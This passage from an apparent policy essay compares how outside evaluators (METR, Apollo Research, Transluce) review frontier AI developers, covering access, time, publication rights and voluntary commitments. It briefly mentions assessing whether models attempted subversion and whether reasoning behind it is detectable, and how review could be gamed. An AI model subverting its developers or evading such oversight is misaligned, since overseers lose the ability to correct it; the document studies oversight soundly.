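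The signatories argue that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture does not meet this condition. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly, although the two already run a joint business group. METR is in a better position because it takes no payment for risk assessments, but its *Featured Research* discloses that companies have given it access and computing credits, which it could lose.

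METR published its own proposal in October 2026. According to Reuters, METR wants developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones quotes METR as wanting access to code and infrastructure, including training code, "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Neither account mentions a minimum period of work. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment there would be narrower than the proposal.

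Under its published norms, Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, refuses work that would misrepresent its results, and shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. These norms bind Apollo's staff but don't entitle them to a developer's time or files.

OpenAI's principles for outside assessments leave more to negotiation. Each engagement begins with an agreed scope, and assessors get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what the evaluation needs (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). That is sensible when the two sides agree on those needs, but if they disagree, OpenAI controls the material. The time allowed also depends on the agreement, which is why Apollo has four months and Transluce has six weeks.

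OpenAI presents these assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the accord, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary, and NPR notes that evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on, so a company could probably fulfill it with a two-day visit from an evaluator.

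The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to setting a minimum time. Signatories undertake to give evaluation teams adequate time, information and access to the model, and the code suggests that 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a way of showing compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding, so a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way. By the detection formula, testers with 20 working days have about a 28 percent chance of finding a fault that takes 60 working days to find on average, compared with 11 percent for the one-week review in the earlier example. Twenty days is a minimum for routine testing and is too short for a slow search.

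Illinois has taken a different approach with a law on audits. A developer can withdraw from an accord but not from a statute that covers it, so a law can ensure that an audit happens. The audit's quality still depends on the auditor's time, access and freedom to choose questions.

### Three bodies compared

The table applies the nine conditions to one internal body and two embedded arrangements. The information on the Safety Advisory Group comes from OpenAI's 2025 framework, that on METR from Reuters, and that on Apollo from thezvi and Mother Jones.

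| Condition | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window opens with a complete file | Not public | Not public | Four months in total. Rule on late material not public |
| Adequate staff | Hours not public | Six people. Duration not public | Six people |
| Project waits by default | No. Leadership can decide without the group | No known power to hold a project | No known power to hold a project |
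| Information and employees | Gets test reports and can ask for more. Right to interview anyone not public | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three exclusions | Selected material. OpenAI chooses the staff |
| Own questions | Can ask for a "deep dive". Wider freedom not public | Not public | Four agreed claims |
| Recorded and protected dissent | Reasoning on record. Treatment of minority views not public | Can dispute redactions publicly | Can report refused attestations and questions it couldn't assess |
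| Secure membership | No. Leadership appoints members for one year | Terms for ending the arrangement not public | Terms for ending the arrangement not public |
| Publication | No known right to publish | No company veto. Narrow redactions | Two reports. No redaction merely for an unfavourable finding |
| Changed decisions | Not public | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

The advisory group clearly lacks two protections, but that doesn't make it nominal. Outsiders can only guess whether it works, because the public doesn't know how long the group gets to review a file, how many hours its members spend, or what has changed because of its advice.

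METR has the broadest access of the three. Model architecture is excluded, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, though Anthropic decides when they do.

Apollo's time is better defined than METR's, and its scope is more rigid. It will assess four claims: training did not reward subversion, strong tests don't elicit it, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These are worth checking about a model, but none of them covers whether OpenAI's own reviewers had time to do their job.

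Another OpenAI assessment may come closer to answering that question. thezvi quotes a plan for Transluce to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, with information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. If the plan goes ahead and Transluce can publish what it learns, outsiders would have some evidence on the last row of the table.

### Cost, leaks and box-ticking

The most obvious objection to the full procedure is that it is slow and expensive. Schuett lists added friction among the drawbacks of internal audit, and requiring systems to wait for review would delay many harmless ones if the reviewers were short of staff. Delaying a useful product also harms the people it would have helped. These are good reasons not to apply the full procedure to every small update, but weaker reasons to skip it for a company's most capable new model, where a mistaken approval could do far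 more harm than a few weeks' delay.

METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risk than assessments of a single model at its public release. A periodic assessment needn't delay a launch or be finished by a launch date, but it may come too late to stop a particular launch, so it can't replace the review before release. Reviews also seem affordable. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, whereas the outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four months of one person's time.

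Leaks are a more serious problem. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by arguing that publishing what drives its progress could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He may well be right, but his argument is about what the public should see, and it applies much less to reviewers who sign binding agreements. According to Clubic, Anthropic already limits the risk of leaks by keeping the METR team's work from METR researchers who collaborate with it on other projects. When a company redacts more, the public has to rely more on the reviewers' word, so their independence becomes more important.

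The strongest objection is that a company could meet every condition and still have a nominal review body. Meyer and Rowan's account of ceremonial structures roughly predicts that organisations will acquire the features outsiders reward. METR acknowledged after its 2025 pilot that its review practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them. Even honest reviewers may be running the wrong tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings in which researchers test a model.

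Planted faults and slower second reviews are harder to reduce to a formality, because they measure what reviewers catch. Companies could still game these tests by planting easy faults or choosing simple files for the second review. An outsider should therefore choose new files and design new faults each time. That outsider would need access to the files and some protection from dismissal.
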